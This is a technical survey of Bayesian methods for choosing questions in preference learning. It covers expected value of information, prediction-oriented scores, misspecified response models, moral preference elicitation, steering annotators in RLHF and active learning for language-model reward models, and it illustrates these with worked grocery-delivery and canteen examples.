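Suppose some customers weigh cost heavily this month because money is tight, but next month everyone will give cost a weight of 1. Grocery delivery will then cost 0.8, and the assistant must decide whether to sign each customer up. Signing up is worth θ − 0.8, which is 1.2 for customers who want the service (θ = 2) and −0.8 for those who don't (θ = 0). The assistant thinks both are equally likely, so the expected benefit is 0.2, and it will sign everyone up if it asks nothing. It would decline to sign a customer up only if it put the probability of θ = 2 below 0.4.

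### What an answer is worth

The expected value of information (EVOI) is the amount by which the learner expects an answer to improve its decision. If U(a, θ) is the benefit of action a to someone with preference θ, then

EVOI(x) = Σ p(y | x) max_a E[ U(a, θ) | y ] − max_a E[ U(a, θ) ],

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, call the first term the posterior expected utility. It is the benefit the learner expects if it hears the answer and then makes the best decision it can.

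At price 1, the assistant expects a yes with probability 0.466. A yes would raise the probability of θ = 2 to 0.735, and signing up would then be worth 0.670. A no would lower the probability to 0.295, so the assistant wouldn't sign the customer up, and the benefit would be zero. The expected benefit with the question is therefore 0.466 × 0.670 = 0.312. Subtracting the 0.2 expected without asking gives an EVOI of 0.112. The EVOI is 0.128 for the free question and 0.028 at price 2.

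EVOI can't be negative under the learner's own beliefs, because the learner can keep its original decision whatever the person answers, which leaves its expected benefit unchanged. Choosing the best decision after each answer can only match or improve on that.

EVOI can be zero for a question that is informative about the preference. If delivery cost only 0.3, the assistant would sign customers up whatever they answered to any one of the three questions, so all three would have an EVOI of zero. Their ETIG (the information they give about θ) would not change. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a learner can stop asking when EVOI is small enough. Stopping would be premature here, because two refusals of the free service would lower the probability of θ = 2 to 0.05 and change the decision.

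EVOI and expected information gain can both be defined as expected reductions in uncertainty. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, measure a learner's uncertainty by the loss it expects from its best available action. If the action is to report a probability for each possibility, and the loss is the negative log of the probability reported for the truth, this uncertainty is entropy, and its expected reduction is expected information gain. If the loss is the negative of the customer's benefit, the expected reduction is EVOI.

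### A better estimate and a worse recommendation

The next table shows how much each kind of customer gains or loses when the assistant asks one question and then decides, averaged over the customer's real answers.

| Customer | Share, according to the assistant | Benefit if the assistant asks nothing | Change after price 0 | Change after price 1 | Change after price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
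| Wants it, normal attitude to cost | 45% | 1.20 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.60 |
| Wants it, weighs cost heavily | 5% | 1.20 | −0.14 | −0.88 | −1.18 |
| Doesn't want it, normal attitude to cost | 45% | −0.80 | +0.40 | +0.58 | +0.70 |
| Doesn't want it, weighs cost heavily | 5% | −0.80 | +0.40 | +0.76 | +0.80 |
| Weighted average (EVOI in the last three columns) | | 0.20 | 0.128 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

The thrifty customer, who wants the service but weighs cost heavily, would get a benefit of 1.2 if the assistant asked nothing. If it asks the question at price 1, it signs them up only if they say yes, which they do with probability 0.27, so their expected benefit falls to 0.32. This loss is a practical effect of negative interference, where an answer moves the estimate away from the truth on average.

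But the free question also makes this customer worse off. It lowers their expected benefit to 1.06, even though it improves the assistant's estimate by an average of 0.145 bits. They say yes 88% of the time, and the assistant signs them up with more confidence, as it would have done without asking. The other 12% of the time they say no, and the assistant wrongly refuses to sign them up. More accurate beliefs about this customer can't improve the decision, because it was already right.

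For ordinary customers who want the service, Price 1 also improves the estimate of their preference, by 0.202 bits on average, but lowers their expected benefit by 0.32. The assistant has to treat people alike until it can tell them apart, so these losses aren't mistakes. It accepts losses for customers who want the service in exchange for larger gains for those who don't. If it is right about the mix of customers, the average benefit can't fall.

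If it is wrong, the average can fall too. Price 1 stops improving the average decision once about 70% of real customers weigh cost heavily. Above that share, asking makes the average decision worse.

### Why the safer question came first

Someone choosing by ETIG would ask about price 1, while someone choosing by EVOI would ask the free question, which is much safer for the thrifty customer. The safer choice is luck, because EVOI uses the same prior and response model as ETIG and so doesn't protect people from the assistant's mistakes about cost.

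The free question has the highest EVOI here because wrongly refusing someone loses 1.2, while wrongly signing someone up loses only 0.8. People who want the service rarely turn it down when it is free, so the free question seldom leads to the larger loss. Raising the delivery cost from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring the two losses closer together without changing the thrifty customer's beliefs or behaviour. Price 1 would then rank first, with an EVOI of 0.166 against 0.159 for the free question.

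A worse prior can also reverse the ranking of the questions. Suppose delivery costs 0.8 but the assistant believes nobody weighs cost heavily. It then values the price-1 question at 0.131 and the free question at 0.128, so it chooses the price-1 question, which is more dangerous for customers who do weigh cost heavily.

The assistant would lose very little in either case by choosing the free question anyway. Such small losses may be common when the goal is a decision. In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) studied locating a source, managing an epidemic and controlling drug doses. They found that the range of nearly optimal experiments was much wider for a specific decision than information gain suggested. A designer with many nearly equal questions to choose from could pick one that the nuisance doesn't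 affect, although Go and colleagues don't propose this.

### When the decision rule doesn't fit the evidence

The proof that EVOI is never negative assumes that whoever makes the decision interprets the answer correctly. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study what happens when a fixed rule makes the decision instead. They split the expected loss in two:

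expected loss under the rule = expected loss of the best decision + incompatibility cost.

The incompatibility cost is the extra loss from following the rule. It can't be negative, but it can grow when the data become more informative.

The same split applies to an assistant with a wrong prior. Suppose 80% of customers weigh cost heavily and an observer knows this, but the assistant thinks the share is 10%. If a customer answers no at price 1, the observer gives θ = 2 a probability of 0.41, just high enough to sign the customer up. The assistant gives it a probability of 0.29 and does not sign the customer up. The question is worthless to the observer because neither answer should change the decision. Asking it still lowers the average benefit from 0.200 to 0.180, and the whole loss is incompatibility cost.

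Iqbal and Rainforth also find the exact condition under which more information can't increase a rule's expected loss, for rules that depend only on a correct posterior over a finite set of possibilities. The expected loss must be a concave function of that posterior, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. If it isn't concave, some more informative experiment will increase the expected loss.

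Suppose a cautious shop signs customers up for a service only when it is at least 80% sure that they want it. It is exactly 80% sure about one customer, so it signs them up, for an expected benefit of 0.8. If the shop first gets one more piece of evidence, the probability is equally likely to fall to 60% or rise to 100%. At 60% the shop refuses, which yields 0, although signing the customer up would still have an expected benefit of 0.4. At 100% it signs them up, for a benefit of 1.2. The expected benefit therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so correct and relevant evidence has made the customer worse off on average.

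In one of Iqbal and Rainforth's simulations, a manufacturer inspects goods before a consumer decides whether to accept them. The consumer suspects four of the 16 zones in each lot and accepts a lot only if at least 80% sure that it is good. One inspection policy came from *Action-BED* (2026), a method that chooses a sequence of experiments to minimise the expected loss of the best action afterwards. This policy stopped inspecting as soon as the manufacturer would have been satisfied, and the consumer accepted fewer than 1% of the lots. Its total loss was 0.648, compared with 0.524 for random inspection and 0.265 for a policy that accounted for the consumer's rule.

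Errors in the learner's model can do similar damage. Callahan and Catanach (2026) show in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* that when the model and the method of inference are wrong, the experiments ranked as most informative can amplify bias and produce confident errors. Iqbal and Rainforth treat this as a special case of their decomposition.

### Scores aimed at what comes next

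EVOI often takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to find the best decision after every possible answer to every candidate question. Vendrov and colleagues reduce this work for large catalogues. They let item features vary continuously, use gradients to search for the best question, and then replace the imaginary items with the nearest real ones. Other researchers still score questions by information, but change what the information is about.

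*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* proposes the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The designer describes the cases x* that the learner will later have to predict, and the score is the average information that an answer y gives about their outcomes y*:

EPIG(x) = E[ I(y; y* | x, x*) ].

An example in the paper shows that measurements can be very informative about a model's parameters but nearly useless for the predictions a learner needs to make. The learner wants to predict a smooth unknown curve between 0 and 1, but measures it at the points M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information these measurements give about the whole curve increases without limit, but they reveal almost nothing about the curve between 0 and 1.

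In a simulated classification task with 100,000 examples to choose from, selecting examples by parameter information led to worse predictions than choosing at random, because it favoured obscure examples. EPIG avoided this. Its advantage over parameter information was especially large in a test where the learner only had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but could ask for the label of any digit. These experiments used labelled data rather than people's preferences, but a preference learner can waste questions in the same way, for instance by asking about dishes it will never serve.

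A second approach asks which decision is best. Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making*, consider a doctor choosing a treatment for a new patient. The learner can look up how some earlier patients responded, and each lookup is expensive. The method works as follows:

1. Draw many possible sets of treatment outcomes for the new patient from the current posterior.
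2. Count how often each treatment comes out best. These shares estimate the probability that it is the best decision.
3. Simulate the result of each possible lookup, update the model, and repeat the count.
4. Choose the lookup that is expected to leave the least entropy in those probabilities.

This method avoids lookups on a treatment that is almost certainly not the best. In tests on simulated and real data, it led to more accurate decisions than the existing methods, but the learner has to retrain the model for every simulated result of every candidate lookup.

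The score also doesn't measure how much the decision matters. If a diner is equally likely to prefer the curry or the soup, a perfectly reliable answer gives 1 bit of information about the best decision, even if she would barely notice the difference between them. The question's EVOI would be almost zero.

The third score comes from research on robots. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a robot doesn't need to tell them apart. They let the designer choose a function f(R, R′) that measures how similar two rewards are in the respects that matter, such as how they rank possible movements. The score for a question is

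Σ p(y | x) E[ f(R, R′) | y ],

where R and R′ are two hypotheses drawn independently from the posterior after answer y. The robot asks the question that should leave its remaining hypotheses most alike in their consequences. Once they all lead to the same behaviour, more questions are pointless, even if the robot is still unsure about the numbers inside the reward function.

### Do they protect the thrifty customer?

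The next table gives all these scores for the service example. For EPIG, the assistant has to predict whether the customer would accept delivery next month at a price of 0.8. For Ellis and colleagues' score, f is 1 if two hypotheses lead to the same sign-up decision and 0 otherwise.

| Question | ETIG (bits) | Information about the best decision (bits) | EPIG (bits) | Agreement between hypotheses | EVOI |
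|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.026 | 0.585 | 0.128 |
| Price 1 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.030 | 0.596 | 0.112 |
| Price 2 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.023 | 0.574 | 0.028 |

Every score except EVOI picks price 1, the question that misleads the thrifty customer. The second and third columns are identical because signing up is the right decision exactly when θ is 2, so an answer gives the same amount of information about θ as about the right decision.

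Making f reflect the stakes wouldn't change the ranking. If f is the benefit lost when the assistant acts on R′ but R is true, the two kinds of mistake average out, because each pair of hypotheses is equally likely to come up in either order. EVOI does depend on the difference in stakes, because it is calculated by assuming that the assistant will make the single best decision given everything it believes.

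More generally, neither EPIG nor the best-decision score should be expected to protect the learner from wrong beliefs. Both are forms of ETIG with a new target, which is a future answer for EPIG and the best decision for the best-decision score, and both treat everything else as a nuisance. They keep the learner from asking about things that will never matter, but they still use its beliefs about the nuisance to predict and interpret answers. A wrong belief about the nuisance can therefore mislead the learner about a future choice, just as it can about θ.

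Ellis and colleagues state that their method assumes the reward closest to the true reward also predicts the person's answers about as well as the true reward does. They call this assumption mild, and it is when the response model is right, but it fails for the thrifty customer at price 1.

### Learning in one place and acting in another

Ellis and colleagues' experiments are the closest to the problem of transfer, since the robot asks its questions in one domain and uses the reward in another. They compared their score with information gain about the reward's parameters in three settings:

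- **Synthetic data.** The reward was a weighted sum of 15 features. Ten of them had a different distribution in the new domain, with values close to −1 or 1. The team tested 50 random sets of weights.
- **A feeding robot.** A simulated robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. It learned from questions about one model of arm, a Sawyer, and the team evaluated the reward on another, a Jaco.
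- **Writing quality.** The questions compared comments from a Reddit forum about veterinary advice, and the team evaluated the learned reward on a philosophy forum. The true rewards were 50 random weightings of features such as sentiment and readability.

In all three settings, the new score beat information gain on every measure used there of how similar the learned reward was to the true one. These measures included how well the learned reward predicted choices in the new domain and how closely it matched the true reward's ranking of the options. The version of the score built for a given measure usually did best on that measure. The exception was the Reddit task, where the version built to predict choices also did best on the ranking measure, possibly because the learner planned only one question at a time.

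In their introduction, Ellis and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer well to new domains", but they don't link the figure to a particular experiment or measure. All their results compare rewards with other rewards, so the 85% presumably describes an improvement in similarity. It doesn't show that feeding or writing improved by 85%. Percentage changes in such measures are also hard to interpret without the starting values.

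The experiments used only simulated answers, generated by the logistic response model with noise tuned so that about 95% agreed with the true reward. The options changed between domains, but the answers weren't shaped by a hidden influence that the robot had misjudged. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a learner should choose questions with the new domain in mind, but they don't test whether it would still do well if it misjudged an influence such as a customer's thrift.

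### Newer methods

Huang and colleagues show that any loss function determines its own best score for choosing data, so the score can be adapted to the learner's purpose. For a broad family of losses, a formula gives the expected loss of the best action, so the learner doesn't have to search for that action after every simulated answer. With squared error, for example, the best action is to report the posterior mean, and the expected loss is the posterior variance. In tests on regression and classification, scores matched to the final loss reduced that loss more than existing methods did. Matching the score to the loss makes it easier to count some mistakes as worse than others, but the score still averages over the learner's own beliefs.

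Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, modify Filstroff and colleagues' score to protect against unexpected changes. The designer specifies a variable that might change and by how much, such as a patient's cholesterol reading and its normal variation. The best decision is then the one whose outcome is best under the least favourable change, and the learner seeks information about that decision. In their experiments, the original score could quickly lead to high confidence in a decision that a small change would overturn. The robust version led to better average and worst-case outcomes when the team disturbed the chosen variable.

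This protects the customer after the decision, but it doesn't protect them from a misreading of their earlier answers. Suppose the assistant allows for cost having a weight of up to 3 next month. In the worst case, signing up is then worth 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4 even to someone who wants the service. The robust decision is therefore never to sign anyone up. No question could change that decision, even though it is wrong for the thrifty customer.

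Martin and colleagues' method comes closer to correcting the beliefs. It trains neural networks on records of earlier conversations, without starting from an explicit model of users, to predict how a user will answer and how satisfied they will be with the final recommendation. It then uses those predictions to calculate EVOI. If many past customers refused delivery at price 1 but were happy with it later, the records would show that a refusal is weak evidence against signing someone up, even if they didn't give cost as the reason.

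The records must cover both the questions and the later setting, though, and new customers must resemble the old ones. The learner would still predict average satisfaction among customers who gave the same answers. If only a few of those who refused were thrifty, it would go on refusing them.

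## What goes wrong when real people answer?

The grocery customers so far have all answered according to the assistant's own formula. Even the thrifty customer fitted one of its four hypotheses. The assistant's only error was to assign that hypothesis a low probability, which enough answers to a mixture of free and priced questions can correct.

The response model may have the wrong form, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the right probabilities for real people's answers. More data may then only make the learner more confident in a wrong conclusion.

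Suppose a customer wants grocery delivery and has a normal attitude to cost, but distrusts free offers. They say yes 73% of the time at price 1, as the formula predicts, but only 50% of the time when delivery is free. None of the four hypotheses fits this customer, because in the formula a lower price never makes a yes less likely. An assistant that asked only about price 1 would become certain that the customer wants the service. If it asked only about free delivery, it would become just as certain that they don't, because people who don't want the service also accept free delivery half the time.

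With a mixture of questions, the assistant favors the hypothesis with the smaller average prediction error. The hypothesis that the customer doesn't want the service adds 0.67 bits of error per question at price 1, and the hypothesis that they do adds 0.63 bits per free question. The assistant therefore concludes that the customer doesn't want the service once free questions make up more than about 52% of the total. Free questions mislead the assistant here, although they were the safe choice when it was wrong about how heavily cost weighs.

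### The mildest dish and the hottest

If the conclusion depends on the mix of questions, a learner that picks the questions also influences the conclusion. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied learners that choose questions by expected information gain and have a model of the wrong form. Active learning bias occurs when such a learner predicts worse, across all the cases it is meant to predict, than the best version of its own model would.

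Suppose a canteen app models a diner's rating of a dish as a straight-line function of how spicy it is, plus constant noise. The most informative dish is then always the mildest or the spiciest, so the app asks only about those two. But this diner likes medium spice. On a spiciness scale x from 0 to 1, her average rating is 40x(1 − x), which is 0 at both ends and 10 in the middle. The app fits a flat line at 0 and predicts that she would hate every dish, including the medium ones she likes most.

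Random questions would also produce a flat line, but at 6.7, the average of her ratings across the menu. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 7.3 points with the chosen questions and 3.0 with random ones. An app that allowed for a curve would have asked about a medium dish too, and would soon have predicted her ratings well.

Sloman and colleagues ran simulations of this kind 1,000 times, with 100 questions each. When the model had the right form, the chosen questions reduced the prediction error faster than random ones, and both ended at the same level. When the truth was a quadratic curve and the model was a straight line, the chosen questions led to worse predictions than random ones. The bias grew with the distance between the model and the truth.

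The damage came from fitting the wrong model to an unrepresentative set of questions. In a linear model, the most informative questions don't depend on the answers, so the learner asked the same ones however wrong its model was. The result therefore can't be explained by a more mistaken model choosing worse questions, as the team had expected it to do.

The team then simulated a preference experiment. The learner could ask whether a person would accept or decline any of 200 gambles, each with some chance of a gain and otherwise a loss. It assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its actual probability. When the simulated people behaved this way, chosen questions and random questions both led to nearly the best possible predictions, and the chosen ones got there faster. In other simulations, people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices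 better and allows people to distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. The learner that chose its questions predicted these people's answers systematically worse than one that asked at random. In this experiment the questions did depend on the answers, so some of the harm may have come from worse questions.

Assuming that people answer more noisily than they do reduced the bias in both settings. With straight lines, raising the assumed standard deviation of the noise from 100 to 1,000 removed it. The higher figure worked almost as well on questions the learner had chosen while assuming 100, so better questions weren't the reason. The fitted line probably didn't improve much either, because with plenty of answers it is about the same whatever noise the model assumes. But assuming more noise makes the predictions vaguer, and the team's measure of error penalises a vague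 mistake less than a confident one. The canteen app would still predict a rating near 0 for a medium curry, only less confidently. The paper also suggests adding some exploratory questions, which would at least give the app a chance to learn that she loves it.

### Which patient should get the kidney?

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines judgements where a wrong model could do serious harm. Its main example is a survey by Boestler and colleagues, in which people decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In one comparison, both patients would gain 25 years of life. One has three elderly dependents, has waited five years and works 10 hours a week, while the other has no dependents, has waited one year and works 30 hours a week.

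According to Keswani and colleagues, learners that choose their questions commonly assume three things:

- The person's preferences are stable and don't depend on the sequence of questions.
- The learner has the right class of model for how the person decides.
- The answers contain only limited noise.

The kidney survey casts doubt on the first and last of these. Participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days, and for many of them the weights that explained their answers varied a lot from day to day. Some of this variation would appear even if their preferences were stable, since 60 answers give only a rough estimate of someone's weights. Six comparisons came up every day, and on some of them people departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time. They seemed to do so more often when they found the choice difficult. The paper also cites psychological research showing that people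 form preferences about unfamiliar matters as they make choices, so their first few answers may not reflect what they later want.

To test how much this matters, Keswani and colleagues simulated people who broke each assumption. Most of these people scored a case with a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. They then checked how often the learned weights predicted each person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons, averaging over 50 people per setting.

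Three learners fitted the same kind of linear model and differed only in how they picked questions. One picked at random, the Bayesian learner used expected information gain, and the boundary learner asked about the pair closest to a tie under its current model. When all the assumptions held, the Bayesian and boundary learners both beat random questions in every setting. The table shows how the Bayesian learner did in other cases.

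| What the simulated person does | Bayesian learner compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Uses 5 features, then only the most important one after 10 questions | Ahead within 10 more questions |
| Uses 5 features, then switches to entirely new weights | Ahead within 20 more questions |
| Uses 10 features, then only the most important one after 20 or 30 questions | Similar or worse for the rest of the 50 questions |
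| Uses 10 features, then switches to entirely new weights | Similar or worse after the switch |
| Follows if–then rules, with few features | Similar or worse |
| Follows if–then rules, with many features | Slightly better after 30 questions |
| Lets a few features affect each other's importance | Better after 30 questions |
| Uses many features that the learner can't see | Little or no advantage after 30 questions |
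| Makes mistakes, mostly on close calls (σ = 2) | Better from about 20 questions |
| Draws slightly different weights for every question | About the same, unless the variation is small |

The size of a change in preferences mattered as well as its timing. When people went from using all the features to using their four most important ones, both the Bayesian learner and the boundary learner recovered and did better than asking random questions.

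After a person's preferences change, all three learners keep fitting the old answers, but the Bayesian and boundary learners also use them to choose new questions. For these two learners, the old answers are probably also harder to outweigh, because both chose questions that would reveal as much as possible about the person's earlier preferences.

The if–then rules were small decision trees. For example, someone might favour patients over 50 but not care about their exact age, a preference no weighted sum can reproduce. Someone might also give more weight to a patient's dependents if the patient is young. A linear model misses that interaction, but when there were few interactions compared with the number of features, it was close enough for chosen questions to help.

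The two kinds of noise had very different effects. In the first kind, the simulated person adds up the features correctly, and then a random error with standard deviation σ shifts the result. Doubling every difference between two patients doubles the difference in their scores but leaves the error the same size, so some questions get much clearer answers than others. The Bayesian learner's response model already allows for an error of this form. In the second kind, the weights vary around an average. Doubling every difference then doubles the error too, so the learner can't get a clearer answer by scaling up the differences.

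Choosing questions rarely did much harm in these simulations, but the cases where it failed are realistic. Ten features isn't many for a survey, and someone who has answered 20 moral dilemmas could well decide that only one feature matters. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the earliest answers or giving them less weight, but the designer would have to know in advance that early answers are unreliable. They didn't test the learners on real people, so their results don't show how often people's moral preferences change this sharply.

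### Weak preferences or careless answers?

It is also hard for a learner to estimate how noisy someone's answers are, because weak preferences can look just like carelessness. Suppose the learner multiplies the utility difference in the logistic model by a consistency parameter c. Like attention that never varies, c only rescales the preferences, so no number of questions can distinguish a low c from weak preferences.

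Designers can avoid this by fixing the scale of the utilities, but a weaker version of the problem often remains. Suppose the value of x dollars is x^a. One person has c = 0.1 and a = 1, which means they value a gamble at its average payoff. Another has c = 0.278 and a = 0.8, which makes them averse to risk. The table shows how often each would take a gamble instead of a guaranteed amount.

| Gamble | Certain amount | a = 1, c = 0.1 | a = 0.8, c = 0.278 |
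|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $40 | $20 | 77% | 77% |
| 80% chance of $10 | $5 | 57% | 60% |
| 50% chance of $40 | $18 | 55% | 46% |

Reliably detecting the difference in the second row would take a few thousand answers. The third question is better because the two people lean in opposite directions, but it would still take hundreds of answers. A learner that assumes the wrong c will therefore tend to compensate with a wrong a, and misjudge the person's attitude to risk.

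Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, found strong correlations of this kind in prominent models of risky choice, categorisation and memory. They argue that these correlations are especially likely when a model combines a function for subjective value with a probabilistic rule for choosing, as most preference learners do. In their simulations, the correlations made estimates less accurate and made it harder to detect differences between groups or links between a parameter and variables outside the model.

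Changing how the model treats errors can help. One of Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues' suggestions is a constant error rate, like the one Boutilier assumed. But a constant error rate discards information about how strong a preference is. *Choice Rules Can Affect the Informativeness of Model Comparisons* (Zilker, 2022) shows this with a choice between a 20% chance of $4 and a 25% chance of $3. Expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory both predict a preference for the $4 gamble, but prospect theory predicts a stronger one. If people make mistakes 10% of the time, both theories predict that 90% of answers will favour that gamble, so the answers can't distinguish them. With a logistic rule, expected utility theory predicts about 52% and prospect theory about 65%.

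### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Researchers usually respond to a poor response model by looking for a better one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing how people answer instead. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns what to do from people's judgements of its behaviour.)

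The participants learned a simple game and then compared pairs of short clips from it. In the game, a vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The most common response model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher point total, called its partial return. Another assumes that they prefer the clip with less regret, which is the number of points lost through the decisions in the clip compared with perfect play. Both models use the logistic formula to turn the difference between the clips into a probability that a person prefers one over the other.

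Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. In clip A it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin, scoring −2 points. In clip B it drives three moves towards the goal, scoring −3. The partial return model predicts that a person will prefer clip A with probability 0.73. But clip A leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal, where it can finish with at most 40 points, while clip B lets it finish with 45. Clip A therefore has a regret of 5 and clip B has none, so the regret model puts the probability that a person will prefer clip A below 0.01.

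The team tried three ways of steering people's answers towards one model or the other. First, they showed each clip's partial return or regret next to the clip, without telling people to use that information. Second, they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities. Third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. They also tested whether training in the delivery game carried over to a new game with a spaceship.

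| What the team changed | Target model | People (steered / control) | Did answers fit the target better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
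| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the quantity is impractical outside an experiment, because the designer would already need to know the reward the system is supposed to learn. Training and wording are practical, but the evidence for them comes from only nine or ten people per group. The significance tests compared individual answers, and one person's habits can affect dozens of answers. The last column gives the team's reading of plotted results, without a significance test.

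Answers that fit the model better didn't always lead to a better reward. In the same game, training people to use partial return made their answers fit that model better but led to a worse reward. The team attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from such answers. The paper's conclusion that all the training led to better rewards doesn't account for this case.

Training people to use regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason. Regret is harder to calculate, and people trained to use it reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to use partial return. The untrained group's answers also fitted the regret model fairly well already, which left less room for improvement.

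Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the team asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to steer them towards a third model, which counts the points in a clip plus the change in expected future points. The shift towards that model wasn't significant, but answers moved significantly towards the regret model (p < 0.05).

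Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see steering people's answers as a way to get cleaner measurements. Everyone in the game had learned the same points, and steering changed how they turned those points into an answer without changing what a coin was worth. If the learner will assume a particular response model anyway, it makes sense to tell people which kind of judgement to make. An assistant could do something similar with the thrifty customer by asking whether they would want grocery delivery if money were no object.

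The same methods could also change the preference itself. Outside a game, nobody tells people beforehand how many points each outcome is worth, and someone trained to judge a route only by its immediate results may come to care less about where it leads. The paper cites evidence that people adjust their answers when they believe these will shape a learning system, and it compares human feedback to a survey, where the wording affects the answer. A leading question may also get an honest answer about something other than the person's preference. The thrifty customer might truthfully say they would want delivery if cost didn't matter, and still not want to pay for it.

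In the game, the cleaner-measurement interpretation is more convincing because the researchers knew the true reward and could check the learned one against it. There is no such check for real preferences. If a learner's predictions improve after it trains people to answer differently, the improvement doesn't show whether it has modeled their preferences more accurately or changed them.

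## Does choosing questions this way help language models learn preferences?

To train a reward model, which scores a language model's responses during training, developers pay people to compare thousands of pairs of responses, and they can choose which pairs to include. An assistant in use can also choose what to ask the person it is talking to. A reward model pools many people's answers, so a mistake in it affects everyone who later uses the language model. A conversation concerns one person, who may tolerate only a few questions.

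### Which responses should people compare?

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving (2022) found no benefit in labeling the pairs with the highest expected information gain (EIG) over picking pairs at random. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) argue that this is because estimates of a large network's uncertainty are biased, and because annotators label pairs in batches, while EIG assumes that the learner updates after every answer. If the learner scores all the pairs once and picks the highest-scoring ones, it gets many near-duplicates, because similar pairs get similar scores. In their tests, only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct.

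Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety:

score = EIG + β × (entropy of the chosen prompts, including this one).

The new term is high for prompts that are far from those already chosen, as measured in the language model's internal representation of text. Because it doesn't depend on labels, the learner can update it after every pick, so a near-copy of a chosen prompt immediately scores lower. The designer sets β, the weight on variety.

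Melo and colleagues tested this with a pool of about 93,000 existing human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict new Reddit comparisons equally well, and 68% fewer for summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data. Plain EIG did no better than random selection on Reddit but helped on the news articles. Larger language models didn't change the Reddit results much.

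### A preference can be clear before it is precise

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to the standard criteria themselves. Many methods for choosing which pairs to label use D-optimal design, which shrinks the volume of the region where the reward model's parameters probably lie, or G-optimal design, which shrinks the largest uncertainty about any one pair. D-optimality is closely related to EIG because the entropy of a normal distribution depends on this volume.

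Both criteria consider how uncertain the learner is about the difference in reward between two responses, but not whether this uncertainty leaves any doubt about which response is better. Suppose the learner has these estimates for three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
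| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 |

Choosing the pair with the largest margin of error selects pair 1, although its first response is almost certainly better. Choosing the pair with the smallest estimated difference selects pair 2. Zhao and Jun's greedy method selects pair 3, which has the most "remaining uncertainty", defined as the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference. The margin would have to shrink by this amount before the plausible range excluded zero.

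The greedy method can require far fewer labels when a few preferences are much weaker than the rest. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d unrelated preferences, all of strength 1 except for one of strength ε. A method that considers only the margin of error needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps asking about every preference until it has determined the weak one. The greedy method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 preferences and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

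A second, more complicated method comes with a general guarantee. With high probability, it learns which response people prefer in every pair, and the main term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of [ zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / (zᵀθ*)² ].

Here z describes a pair, θ* is the true reward parameter, and λ is the share of labels each pair gets. The numerator is the variance of the estimated difference under that allocation, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. Labels should therefore go where they reduce the variance of the estimated difference for pairs whose true difference is small.

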